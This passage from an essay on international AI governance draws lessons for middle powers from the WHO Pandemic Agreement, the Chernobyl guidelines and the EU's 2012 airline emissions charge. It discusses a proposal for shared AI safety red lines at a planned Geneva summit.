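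Governments took far longer after COVID-19. They had no comparable draft of a new treaty when the disease began to spread in early 2020, and the World Health Organization adopted its Pandemic Agreement only in May 2025. By then the United States had left the talks. That agreement covered many more subjects and divided rich and poor countries over money and vaccines, so the lack of a draft explains only part of the delay. The Chernobyl guidelines also came from an agency to which both superpowers belonged. The United States and China might trust a text less if it came from a coalition that had excluded them.

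Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to prepare a common safety agenda and clear red lines for the Geneva summit in June 2027. According to PYMNTS, they cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as signs that collective action can work. They hope such action on AI would encourage the United States and China to adopt stronger safeguards.

Aviation shows how outsiders can influence later rules. In January 2012, the EU began to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions on flights to and from Europe. The United States, China, India and Russia objected, and Congress passed a law that let the US government forbid American airlines to comply. The EU suspended the charge for most intercontinental flights that November. But the dispute helped push governments to negotiate a worldwide scheme, which they adopted in 2016. The scheme lets airlines offset the growth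 in their emissions instead of cutting them, so the EU got a global rule much weaker than its own.
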